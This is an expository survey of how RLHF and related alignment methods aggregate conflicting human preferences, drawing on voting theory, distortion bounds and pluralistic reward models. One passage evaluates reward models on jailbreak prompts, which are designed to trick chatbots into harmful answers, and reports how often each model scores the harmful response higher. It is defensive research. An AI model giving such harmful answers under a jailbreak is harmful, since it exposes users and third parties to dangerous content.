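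Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences, and its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, then the group ranking must always copy one particular person's. The second condition is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Borda violates it, which is why adding comparisons with Z, or a paraphrase of the separate answer, could reverse the order of two other responses. According to Stanford, Borda satisfies a weaker condition, in which the group's ranking of two options may also depend on how many options each person ranks between them.

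So no way of merging rankings would remove every fault described here. But the theorem doesn't show that all rules are equally bad, or that a system can't serve people who disagree. It assumes that the rule takes only rankings as input, handles every possible combination of them, and returns a single ranking. A developer could measure how strongly people feel, give different users different answers, or choose among answers at random, as maximal lotteries do. When preferences line up along a single scale, simple majority voting works.

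Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related theorem. Any rule for picking one winner from three or more options, each of which can win, either follows a dictator or sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives annotators a reason to lie. In the example with the paraphrase, members of the 70% could restore the pooled answer's lead by claiming to like the mixed answer least. Paid annotators have little motive to do this and rarely know what else is in the data. Users who rate a deployed product and care about a political topic might have a motive, and there might be enough of them to change the result.

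### When each pair has one annotator

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works well in practice, even though training breaks so many rules of good voting, because the usual way of collecting data avoids some of the problems. They assume that exactly one annotator compares each pair of responses to a prompt. Every recorded win rate is then either 0% or 100%, and the Borda order depends only on how many comparisons each response won. A response that beat all the others has the most wins, so it gets the highest reward. If the recorded results form a consistent ranking, the fitted rewards reproduce it.

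The assumption fits InstructGPT's data and HH, which both have one annotator per prompt. But the guarantee applies to the answer that wins the recorded comparisons, which may not be the one that would win among the whole public. In the 70–30 example, with one answer of each kind and a different random annotator for each pair, most of the public prefers the pooling answer to each alternative, but it wins both of its recorded comparisons only 49% of the time. The mixed answer wins both of its comparisons 30% of the time, and the results form a cycle the other 21% of the time. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once, so in effect it again averages the labels of different annotators, and the Borda pattern can return.

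Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", because it results from the cost of hiring more annotators. They recommend that developers who collect several judgements per pair replace those judgements with the majority's choice before training. The fit then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. This method also respects unanimity when every response can have its own reward. In the example with the paraphrase, pooling beats all three rivals and again comes first.

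The drawback is that a majority of 51% then counts as much as one of 99%. Many developers already train on majority labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed the effect by training a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5, using labels combined across annotators. When annotators agreed on the better response, the model's scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 on average. When annotators were strongly split, the scores still differed by 1.34. A policy trained on such a model would learn to favour one response almost as strongly when people disagree as when they agree.

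Another, simpler explanation for RLHF's success is that on many prompts people mostly want the same thing, such as a correct answer in clear prose, so almost any reasonable voting rule picks it.

### Detecting hidden disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects annotators' choices but that the reward model can't see, including who the annotator was and what instructions they had. Their proposal, *distributional preference learning* (DPL), predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. For a comparison in which an annotator preferred A to B, training reduces

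loss = −log Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is a curve much like the logistic function. If responses of a certain kind sometimes win easily and sometimes lose badly, the model can fit the data better by widening their range. A second version spreads probability over a fixed set of possible scores.

The researchers tested distributional preference learning (DPL) on the HH dataset, in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A model trained on both halves isn't told which standard applied to each comparison. When DPL represented the possible scores for each response as a bell curve, r², the share of the variation in scores explained by the responses themselves, was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. DPL therefore detected the conflict between the two standards without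 any labels identifying them.

The conflict matters for *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, because a harmful answer can look very helpful. The researchers took pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also checked how often the models' scores matched people's judgements about which of two harmless answers was more helpful. The cautious versions of DPL rate a response by a score near the bottom of its range, at the 1st percentile.

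| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, bell curve | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, bell curve, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, fixed scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL, fixed scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

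DPL by itself made the problem slightly worse. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, which cut the rate from 25.1% to 13.4% in the better version but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. The experiment tested reward models on prepared pairs and didn't use the models to train a chatbot. The disagreement was also between two sets of instructions, which is probably easier to detect than disagreement among people who follow the same instructions.

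Detection is also limited in principle, because unsure annotators and divided ones can produce the same win rates. Shirali and colleagues proved that, without information about annotators, no method in a broad class that includes most practical ones can reliably estimate how much people's reward gaps vary. The ranges DPL reports therefore depend partly on the shape it assumes for them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had better data, with several people's judgements of each pair. They used every individual judgement to train reward models that predict a range of scores, and these models were considerably better than standard ones at telling divisive pairs from settled ones.

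Cautious scoring treats every divisive answer as a risk, so it isn't a general remedy for disagreement. It makes sense when people disagree over whether an answer is helpful or harmful. In the Pell Grant example, though, most students mildly dislike the answer that mentions the grant, and a few benefit greatly from it. The low end of that answer's range of scores reflects only the mild dislike, so a cautious reward model would still steer the chatbot away from information low-income students need.

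## What comparisons hide about users' welfare

Whether a chatbot should mention the Pell Grant depends on how much low-income students gain from the information and everyone else loses. Comparisons record only which answer each student picked. If the developer also doesn't know who made which choice, very different populations can produce the same data.

### Two populations with the same win rate

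Suppose 60% of people favour response A by 2 units of reward and 40% favour response B by 6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 60% pick A 88% of the time and the 40% almost never do, so A wins 53% of comparisons in this divided population. A also wins 53% in a uniform population where everyone favours it by 0.118. But average welfare is 1.2 higher with B in the divided population and 0.118 higher with A in the uniform one. If each person makes one anonymous choice, the developer can't tell which population made the comparisons, however many there are.

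The ambiguity comes from the shape of the logistic curve. If the chance of picking A rose in a straight line with the reward gap, we could calculate the average gap from the average chance. But the curve flattens, so doubling a gap from 3 to 6 raises the chance by less than 5 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues point out that any curved relationship between gaps and choices causes this problem, even with only two responses.

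Shirali and colleagues proved a similar impossibility for every continuous model of choice. Suppose we multiply everyone's rewards in any population by 100, then add indifferent people until the original group makes up 1% of the total. Average welfare stays the same, but every win rate is within half a percentage point of 50%. With a larger multiplier, any fixed number of comparisons looks like a series of coin tosses, whichever response has the higher average, so no sample size is large enough to reveal the better response in every population.

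Standard training settles the question by fitting one reward function that gives strong preferences too little weight, as in the Pell Grant example. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that when rewards are weighted sums of features and the differences between responses follow a bell curve, the fit averages people's feature weights, but counts each person in proportion to the variance of their choices. The people who care or know most about the answer have the least influence, because their choices vary least. Someone who picks one response 60% of the time has a variance of 0.24, compared with about 0.01 for someone who picks it 99% of the time.

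### Whether rewards can be added across people

Average welfare makes sense only if a unit of reward means the same for everyone. But the reward gap fitted to a person's choices reflects how consistently they choose, and they may be consistent because the difference matters to them or because they read carefully. Suppose the 40% who seem to favour B by 6 really favour it by 2, but choose three times as sharply as everyone else. Their choices would be the same, yet average welfare would then favour A by 0.4. Most theory in this area assumes that everyone chooses equally sharply, and choices alone can't show whether that is true.

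The best-known argument for adding people's rewards is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Aouad and colleagues cite as their reason for using the average. Harsanyi assumed that each person values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values, that society should do the same, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is. Society's value for an outcome can therefore depend only on how much each person values it. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each person the midpoint of their two values, so it must give society the midpoint of its own two values. Weighted sums of people's values, plus a constant, are essentially the only functions that always meet this condition.

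The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Weighting users equally requires a common unit, which brings back the problem of sharpness. Amartya Sen objected that numbers describing how people choose between gambles needn't measure how well off those people are. The objection is stronger for rewards fitted to comparisons, because their scale comes from the randomness in people's choices rather than from choices between gambles.

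Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's assumption about society. Suppose two users want opposite answers, and each values the answer they want at 1 and the other at 0. A policy that always satisfies the first user gives the same average welfare as one that chooses the answer by tossing a coin, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, society has to be indifferent between the two policies. The objection is relevant to language models because a model's policy is a gamble over responses.

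A weighted sum also ignores how rewards are spread across people. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that if an improvement matters more to people who are worse off, their rewards should already reflect it. That reply is reasonable for ideal measures of welfare but less convincing for rewards inferred from clicks.

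Shirali and colleagues argue for averages on different grounds. Even a developer who knew every user type's choices perfectly could infer each type's rewards only up to a constant, which can differ between types, because choices in the Bradley–Terry model depend only on differences between rewards. They therefore require that adding any constant to a type's rewards should not change the combined ranking of responses.

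Many familiar rules fail this test. In the example above, *Nash welfare*, the product of people's rewards, is 4 for the equal response and 3 for the unequal one (counting each half of the population as one person). A rule that maximises the lowest reward also favours the equal response, whose lowest reward is 2 rather than 1. Adding 5 to the second half's rewards for both responses changes nobody's choices, and the averages still tie. But both rules now favour the unequal response, because its Nash welfare is 18 compared with 14 and its lowest reward is 3 compared with 2.

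According to the proof, only affine combinations (weighted sums plus a constant) pass the test. The proof assumes that there are enough responses for rewards to take any value in some interval, and that the combined score either changes continuously with people's rewards or always moves in the same direction as those rewards. It also assumes that a response's score depends only on the rewards for that response. The Borda score isn't an affine combination but still ranks responses consistently, because it also uses the rewards for other responses.

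This last assumption limits what the proof shows about fairness. A developer could measure each type's gain over the reference policy's usual answer and then maximise the smallest gain. Adding a constant to a type's rewards wouldn't change its gains, so this rule is well defined. It falls outside the theorem because it uses the reward of a second response, the usual answer, as a zero point. The proof therefore shows that comparisons don't supply a zero point, which egalitarian rules need but averages don't. It doesn't rule out good reasons for a developer to choose one. It also doesn't establish equal weights, which Shirali and colleagues choose because they think counting people unequally would need a strong justification.

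### How much welfare can be lost

Even when comparisons can't identify the best response, they may still lead to a fairly good one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much welfare can be lost. For one population, they divide the average welfare of the best policy, chosen with full knowledge of everyone's rewards, by the average welfare of the policy a method produces. The method's *distortion* is the highest value of this ratio over all populations. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the best possible average welfare.

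In their model, every reward lies between 0 and 1, and a person picks response x over response y with probability σ(η(r(x) − r(y))), where η is the choice sharpness. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

even with unlimited people. This is the logistic curve's slope at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and η, so it measures how much the curve bends. For large η it is about η/2. If people would pick the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, η is log 99, or about 4.6, and the bound is 2.34.

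The proof constructs a population in which either response in any comparison is equally likely to win. At η = 4.6, suppose 2.3% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 97.7% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.01. The minority almost always picks the special response, and the majority is slightly more likely to pick any other, so the special response wins half of its comparisons. People are also evenly split between any two ordinary responses. The special response has an average welfare of 0.023, against 0.0098 for the others, but a method that sees only the comparisons has to guess which response it is, and with many responses it will almost always guess wrong.

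The ratio in this example is large, but the loss is only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss would be larger if the majority cared more. If they valued the ordinary responses at 0.5, a minority of 45% would be enough to make both responses equally likely to win every comparison. The special response would then have an average welfare of 0.45 and the others 0.27. The loss would rise to 0.18, even though the ratio would fall to 1.7.

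The guarantee depends on people making mistakes. Older research on voting assumes that people always choose the option they value more, and under that assumption the Borda count has infinite distortion. Random errors help because their frequency gives some evidence of how strongly people feel. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that this evidence disappears when choices are perfectly reliable. The bound therefore rises as annotators become more consistent.

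RLHF doesn't attain the best possible guarantee, but another method, Nash learning from human feedback, does. Without a KL limit, RLHF always gives the response with the highest Borda score, and Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is then at least about η when η is large. The distortion is at most the square of the unavoidable factor, or 5.5 at η = 4.6. The same bounds apply to DPO, which is equivalent to RLHF in their model. The leaderboard Chatbot Arena also fits a single Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, so its top-ranked language model could be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one.

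### Whether RLHF is much worse than necessary

RLHF's distortion can be far higher when a KL limit applies. Here is a case adapted from Gölz and colleagues, with η = 4.6.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 96.5% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward for 3.5% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average welfare | 0.193 | 0.035 | 0.965 |
| Win rate against C | 4.1% | 4.4% | – |

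Suppose C appears in the data 1,000 times as often as A or B. Almost every comparison involving A or B is then against C. B beats C slightly more often than A does because the minority likes B so much, so the reward model scores B above A. A beats B in 69% of their direct comparisons, but there are too few of these to change the order.

This error matters only when the policy can't give response C freely. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often and gives C with a probability of 10^−100. Under a KL limit of log 2 (about 0.69), the policy can move almost entirely to A or to B but can't give C often enough to matter. RLHF gives B about 99% of the time, for an average welfare of 0.037. Always giving A would produce about five times as much welfare. This ratio grows exponentially with η and reaches about 500 in a similar example at η = 10. If the data-collection process also doesn't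 pick the two responses in each pair independently, no bound that depends only on η holds for RLHF.

The example relies on C dominating the data even though the reference policy almost never produces it, which is a strange combination. Gölz and colleagues acknowledged this and left open how RLHF performs when the compared responses come from the reference policy.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues studied this question for a version of RLHF with *reward clipping*, which caps extreme rewards. They found that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the data and the reference policy. Let B be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's share of the data and its probability under the reference policy. For a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion is proportional to η · B, ignoring logarithmic factors.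 When there is no mismatch, the distortion is at most proportional to η, which is the best any method can achieve apart from a constant factor.

This largely settles why RLHF can fail so badly. The two papers are consistent, since the exponential example is correct and the later analysis explains it. In the example, the log ratio for response C is about 230. If the data contained a response only ten times as often as the reference policy produced it, the log ratio would be about 2.3. So developers have a practical reason to collect comparisons of the reference policy's own responses, because public datasets of other models' responses are riskier. Even similar models can assign very different probabilities to a long answer, because the differences add up over its word-pieces. An average difference of 0.1 in log probability per piece adds up to 30 over 300 pieces.

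The result doesn't show that RLHF is as good as the best alternative. A constant factor can still be important, and the earlier lower bound of about η, roughly twice the unavoidable loss, applies even when the data come from the reference policy. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes RLHF without a mismatch as nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. That is too strong for the worst case, since at η = 4.6 even an optimal method can lose more than half of the achievable average welfare. Neither set of bounds shows whether real populations come anywhere near the worst case, which is an empirical question.

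### What richer data adds

Linking even two choices by the same person helps a lot. Suppose everyone compares A and B twice, deciding afresh each time. People would give the same answer both times in 87% of cases in the divided population, but in only 50% in the uniform population, where everyone is nearly indifferent. The developer doesn't need to know anything else about the annotators. Many annotators already judge hundreds of pairs, and the 115 behind the HH dataset averaged nearly 1,500 comparisons each.

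Shirali and colleagues use linked choices to correct DPO. Ordinary DPO predicts a win rate from the average reward gap as if everyone had that gap. The corrected version adds a term for disagreement:

P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ(h) + ½ · σ″(h) · V

Here h is the difference between the implicit rewards of A and B, V is the variance of the reward gap across people, and σ″ measures how the logistic curve bends. When h is positive, σ″ is negative, so disagreement pulls the predicted win rate towards 50%. If the variance is small, an observed win rate of 60% implies a larger average gap than ordinary DPO would estimate.

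To estimate V, the developer trains a model on pairs of choices, with both choices in a pair made by the same person. The model predicts how often one person would pick A twice. Subtracting the square of A's win rate from this prediction gives the variance of people's choice probabilities, which is 0.185 in the divided population and zero in the uniform one. Dividing that variance by the square of the logistic curve's slope gives an estimate of V. The model can learn from a person's choices between different pairs of options, so nobody has to answer the same question twice.

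The correction is only approximate because it accounts for how much people's gaps vary, but not for whether the people on one side feel more strongly than those on the other. In the earlier example with three summary lengths, the corrected method would still slightly favor the medium summary, which has the lowest average welfare, when training starts from an even split. In their experiments, Shirali and colleagues found that the correction worked better when they multiplied the correction term by more than the theoretical value of 1.

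Two comparisons per person can reveal much more if each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are then enough to identify the whole distribution of user types, while one isn't. The developer can then maximise average welfare, Nash welfare or any other combination. This is compatible with the theorem about affine combinations, because a weighted sum of features has a built-in zero point. The result requires the features to include whatever people care about.

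Asking people to choose the best of three responses also helps. Suppose half of users rank the couple's answers in the order pooled, mixed, separate, the other half rank them in reverse, and everyone chooses without error. Every pair splits 50 to 50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when people see all three answers, nobody in the divided population picks the mixed one, while a third of indifferent people would. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, under suitable assumptions, best-of-three choices identify people's underlying preferences almost completely. Developers commonly break such choices into separate pairs before training, which may discard this information.

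Response times can also indicate the strength of a preference, which a click doesn't show. People often decide quickly when one option is clearly better for them. Recording response times takes almost no effort, but they also depend on reading speed, distractions and the length of the answers. A developer would have to separate these effects before treating a quick choice as a strong preference.

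The *sign estimator* of Aouad and colleagues needs no extra data, but it assumes that people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average. For each person who likes a response more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. If responses A and B have equal average rewards, these differences cancel and each response wins half the time. If A's average is higher, A wins more than half the time, so the majority in each pair always chooses the response with higher average welfare.

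The method therefore replaces the logistic loss with one that counts wrong predictions, so the reward model learns to predict which response wins, regardless of how confident the prediction is. When rewards are weighted sums of features, the method recovers the average weights up to a common scale. That is enough for training, because changing the scale of every reward has the same effect as changing β. With n comparisons, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), however many features there are.

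Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on simulated people based on real users, without imposing symmetry. The standard reward model disagreed with the simulated population's average preferences on 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator disagreed on 8%. The angle between the estimated and true feature weights fell from 63° to 41°, which is still a large error. In the divided population described above, the sign estimator would wrongly choose A, because the minority's preference is much stronger than the majority's. The Pell Grant example has the same asymmetry. Symmetry may be reasonable for tastes such as tone or length, but assuming it rules out cases where a few people have much more at stake.

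Knowing which groups users belong to can also help. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and measured welfare with ratings they had held back. With a single policy for everyone, trained by Nash learning from human feedback, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28. A policy that took account of group membership reduced this to 1.08. Both figures are small compared with the worst-case bounds, though choosing a coffee is a much simpler problem than answering an open question. If group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, the worst-case bound does not improve.

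### A limit on direct methods

If a developer knows every user type and has one person of each type judge every pair, they should be able to train the policy directly for average welfare. Shirali and colleagues found a loss that does this, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree.

The divided population shows why agreement is informative. Represent it by five equally common types, three that favour A by 2 and two that favour B by 6. All five pick A with a probability of about 0.000004, because both B-favouring types would have to make an unlikely mistake. All five pick B with a probability of about 0.0017. So when they agree, they choose B 99.8% of the time, although A wins most individual choices. In general, when all types agree, the chance that they have picked A is

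σ( number of types × average reward gap )

Here the average gap is −1.2, and σ(−6) is 0.2%. The loss is DPO's loss, applied only to unanimous pairs, with the difference in implicit rewards multiplied by the number of types. With unlimited data, minimizing it gives the policy that maximizes average welfare minus the KL penalty.

In this example, the five types agree on only about one pair in 590, and training discards the rest. With more types or sharper disagreements, unanimous pairs would be even rarer. The training set would also shrink most on the subjects where people disagree, which are the reason the extra labels were worth collecting.

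Shirali and colleagues proved that if there are more than three types of users and they follow Bradley–Terry, any direct loss that reliably finds the best policy has to ignore every pair on which the types disagree. The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give the responses. It doesn't cover corrected DPO, because that method also uses a separately trained model of people's choices, but corrected DPO only approximates the best policy.

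Training a separate reward model for each type avoids the problem. The developer can train each model on all of its type's choices, average the models' scores and train the policy on the average. Every judgement then contributes, including those on which the types disagree. This gives reward learning an advantage it lacks with anonymous data, where RLHF and DPO can produce exactly the same policy. But the developer has to train and store several reward models and know each annotator's type. The average is also still meaningful only to the extent that all the types choose with the same sharpness.

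## Ways to serve users who disagree

Developers who can't train a separate reward model for each type of user and average them can instead change how a single policy combines people's choices, or give different users different policies.

### Choosing responses by lottery

Suppose 40% of people rank the couple's answers in the order pooled, mixed, separate. Another 35% rank them mixed, separate, pooled, and 25% rank them separate, pooled, mixed. Pooled then beats mixed by 65 to 35, mixed beats separate by 75 to 25, and separate beats pooled by 60 to 40. If a model always gives the same answer, a majority would prefer a different one, whichever answer it gives.

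A *maximal lottery* picks an answer at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other answer or lottery beats it on average. The majority margins here are 0.30 for pooled over mixed, 0.50 for mixed over separate and 0.20 for separate over pooled. Let *p*, *m* and *s* be the probabilities of pooled, mixed and separate. A rival who always gives the pooled answer gains 0.30 whenever the lottery picks mixed and loses 0.20 whenever it picks separate. The same reasoning for the other two answers gives three conditions for the rival to break even:

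0.30·m = 0.20·s (rival gives pooled)

0.50·s = 0.30·p (rival gives mixed)

0.20·p = 0.50·m (rival gives separate)

In a three-way cycle, the lottery picks each answer with a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Here it gives the pooled answer 50% of the time, the separate answer 30% and the mixed answer 20%. The pooled answer is most likely because the only answer that beats it, the separate one, loses heavily to the mixed one. The mixed answer has the highest Borda score, 0.53, but the lottery picks it least often.

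If one answer beats every other, the lottery always gives that answer. In the earlier example with a 73–27 split, everyone would get the pooled answer, as they would with a 51–49 split. Maximal lotteries therefore resolve cycles fairly, but they don't divide responses between a majority and a minority. Halpern and colleagues note that exact duplicates of a response affect Borda scores but not maximal lotteries. Near-duplicates can still affect the lotteries, however similar they are.

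### Nash learning from human feedback

A prompt has too many possible responses to list them all and compute the lottery directly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes training a language model to approximate it. The method replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two responses as input and predicts the chance that a random person prefers the first. Because the preference model doesn't assign each response a score, it can represent a cycle. With enough data and a flexible enough network, its predictions also don't depend on which responses the developer compared.

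The preference model defines a game between two policies, in which each policy tries to produce the response that people prefer. The developer looks for

π\* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′) ]

This is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. With one prompt and no KL penalty, it is the maximal lottery. When each player has a penalty of β times its KL divergence, the game has a single equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by switching policies alone.

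Training against a copy of the current policy may never converge. In the couple's case, a policy that mostly gave the pooled answer would shift towards the separate answer, then the mixed one, then back to the pooled one. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, stabilises training by using a blend of the current policy and the reference policy as the opponent. At each step, it samples one response from the current policy and one from the blend. The preference model estimates the chance that the current policy's response wins, and the reward is that chance minus the KL penalty. If each response has its own adjustable probability, the policy's divergence from the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as 1/T over T steps.

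Munos and colleagues tested this on summaries of forum posts, with Google's PaLM 2 language model as the judge. The best version beat a policy trained with RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons. A policy trained only to beat the reference model did so 94.3% of the time but beat the RLHF policy just 14.8% of the time, which suggests that training against a fixed opponent is a poor approach. They caution that the comparison between Nash learning and RLHF isn't entirely fair, because the two methods used different learned models. The experiment also provides little evidence about users who disagree, because a single language model was the judge.

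### Why Nash learning has the best distortion bound

Nash learning attains the lowest distortion, or worst-case welfare loss, that any method can guarantee from anonymous comparisons, and Brodkey and colleagues give a short version of the proof. Suppose a person's reward is *u* for the lottery's response and *v* for the best policy's response, both between 0 and 1. The chance that she picks the lottery's response minus the chance that she picks the other is at most a weighted difference of the two rewards:

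2σ(η(u − v)) − 1 ≤ 2η(L·u − ℓ·v)

Here η is choice sharpness, L = 1/4 is the logistic curve's slope at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and η. The inequality holds because the curve is steepest at zero. A gain in reward therefore raises the margin at a rate of at most L, while a loss lowers it at a rate of at least ℓ.

No policy beats the lottery, so the lottery's margin against the best policy, averaged over all users, is at least zero. If W is the lottery's average welfare and W\* is the best policy's, then L·W − ℓ·W\* is at least zero, so W\*/W is at most L/ℓ. At η = 4.6, this bound is 2.34, the same as the loss that no method can rule out. RLHF has no such guarantee, because the response with the highest Borda score may lose a direct comparison with the best one.

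Gölz and colleagues proved that the bound still holds under a KL limit, provided the best policy must meet the same limit. This is true for any reference policy and any way of sampling the pairs. In the earlier example, RLHF chose response B because of its results against a response the policy could almost never give. Nash learning would choose A, which wins 69% of direct comparisons with B.

A worst-case guarantee can still allow a poor result for a particular population. In the divided population from the previous section, A wins 53% of comparisons, so Nash learning without a KL limit always gives A, even though B's average welfare is 1.2 higher. Nash learning can also serve some groups badly. In the coffee experiment, its worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28, while an untrained policy, which served all four coffees equally often, scored 1.12. Training raised average welfare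 but lowered it for several groups.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*Max-min training* aims to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version that infers the groups from the data. It requires a record of which comparisons came from the same annotator, but not of which group each annotator belongs to.

1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
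2. Each annotator joins the group whose reward model best predicts her choices.
3. The developer retrains each reward model on its own group's comparisons, and repeats the sorting until the groups stop changing.
4. At each step of reinforcement learning, the developer finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and trains the policy on that group's reward.

The researchers used GPT-4 to play 60 annotators, half with one set of preferences and half with another. By the fourth round, the algorithm had sorted all of them correctly. The researchers then trained Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the original model on 50 prompts. These are the win rates for one pair of groups:

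| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| One reward model, equal numbers of A and B | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, ten A annotators for each B | 55.1% | 45.1% |

With ten A annotators for each B, the single reward model predicted only 42% of group B's choices, which is worse than guessing. The second row is the fairest comparison for max-min, because the max-min data apparently also contained equal numbers of each group. In that comparison, group B gained 8 points and group A lost nothing, but 50 prompts are too few to measure small differences. Simulated annotators who follow two fixed instructions are also much easier to sort into groups than real people.

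Chakraborty and colleagues found no clear harm to the majority from max-min, but the harm can be large. Suppose 90% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the other 10% value them the reverse. Always giving A yields average welfare of 0.9. Max-min gives each answer half the time, which leaves everyone with 0.5. It would do the same if the minority were one user in a thousand. Max-min also needs a zero point, which comparisons don't supply, so the developer has to decide what counts as doing badly.

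A *welfare floor* is a milder protection, under which the developer maximises average welfare on the condition that no person or group falls below a set level. With a floor of 0.2, the policy in the example gives A 80% of the time, and average welfare is 0.74. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) showed that the best policy under a floor is the same as the one that maximises a weighted average of welfare, with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. This result assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features. Max-min corresponds to setting the highest floor that everyone can meet at once.

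They applied this to 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment, the dataset with the couple's question. Under both RLHF and the policy with the highest average welfare, some annotators did worse than if the model had picked responses at random. Higher floors protected them but lowered average welfare, and a small number of annotators accounted for the drop. The calculation describes each response with only 15 features, so it may leave out things the annotators cared about. Still, a modest floor seems a better default than max-min, which lets one very unusual group determine what everyone else gets.

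### Keeping several reward functions

All these methods produce one policy for everyone, but a developer can also keep several. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) starts from the share of people who prefer each response in a pair, without knowing who they are, and looks for a weighted set of reward functions that disagree as often as people do. If 73% of people prefer pooled to mixed, the reward functions that rank pooled higher should have 73% of the total weight.

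Two reward functions can reproduce the three results in the 73–27 example, which no single set of rewards could. One ranks pooled above mixed above separate and has a weight of 0.73, and the other has the reverse ranking and a weight of 0.27. Real populations have many more viewpoints, but the number of reward functions doesn't have to grow with the number of people. The paper proves that a number of functions proportional to 1/ε is enough for an average error of ε, and that the set can leave out extreme outliers without losing much accuracy.

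Each reward function produces its own policy, and Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to use these policies together. The system could show the couple several answers side by side, combine them into a consensus statement, let a user choose the policy closest to her views, or pick a policy at random for each conversation. Showing several answers suits advice about money, because the couple can see that reasonable people disagree. It is less suitable for tasks like writing an email, where someone wants a single draft.

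A set of reward functions can match how people split on every pair of answers and still misrepresent what they think. Every pair splits evenly if half the population ranks the answers pooled, mixed, separate and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair also splits evenly if half ranks the answers mixed, separate, pooled and the other half ranks them pooled, separate, mixed. Nobody in the first population puts the mixed answer first, but half of the second does. Someone who has only the pairwise comparisons can't tell which population they came from.

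### Policies for known groups

If the developer knows which groups a user belongs to, the policy can depend on those groups. But a user may be over 60, a parent and an expert, and training a separate policy for every combination of groups would leave very little data for each.

Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm maintains one mix of responses per group and blends the mixes for a user who belongs to several groups. Each training user makes a single comparison, which updates the mixes for all of that user's groups. The final policy approximately has the Nash property in every group at once, meaning that no fixed mix of responses beats it by much among the members of any group. The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

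In one test, a language model played people with different ages, education and tastes, and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.07 under the group-based policy, compared with 1.36 under Nash learning and 1.74 under an untrained policy that gave all six answers equally often. The researchers used a separate sample of ratings to pick the groups, partly by how much their preferences differed from the average. Grouping would help much less if knowing a person's group did little to predict what they want.

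### A reward for each user

Personalised methods estimate a reward function for each user. No single user makes enough comparisons to train a whole reward model, so these methods learn most of the model from everyone's comparisons and only a small part from each user's own.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) represents each user by a *latent variable*, a short list of numbers. One network estimates this list, and the uncertainty of the estimate, from a few of her comparisons. The reward model takes a response and the list as input. Training adjusts the two networks together to predict people's choices. The policy also receives the list, so it can adapt to a new user once she has made a few comparisons.

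Comparisons don't put different users' rewards on the same scale, so the users with the largest rewards could dominate a policy trained on all of them. The paper addresses this by keeping every user's rewards within a common range, and tests the method on three simulated robotics tasks and two language tasks with conflicting preferences.

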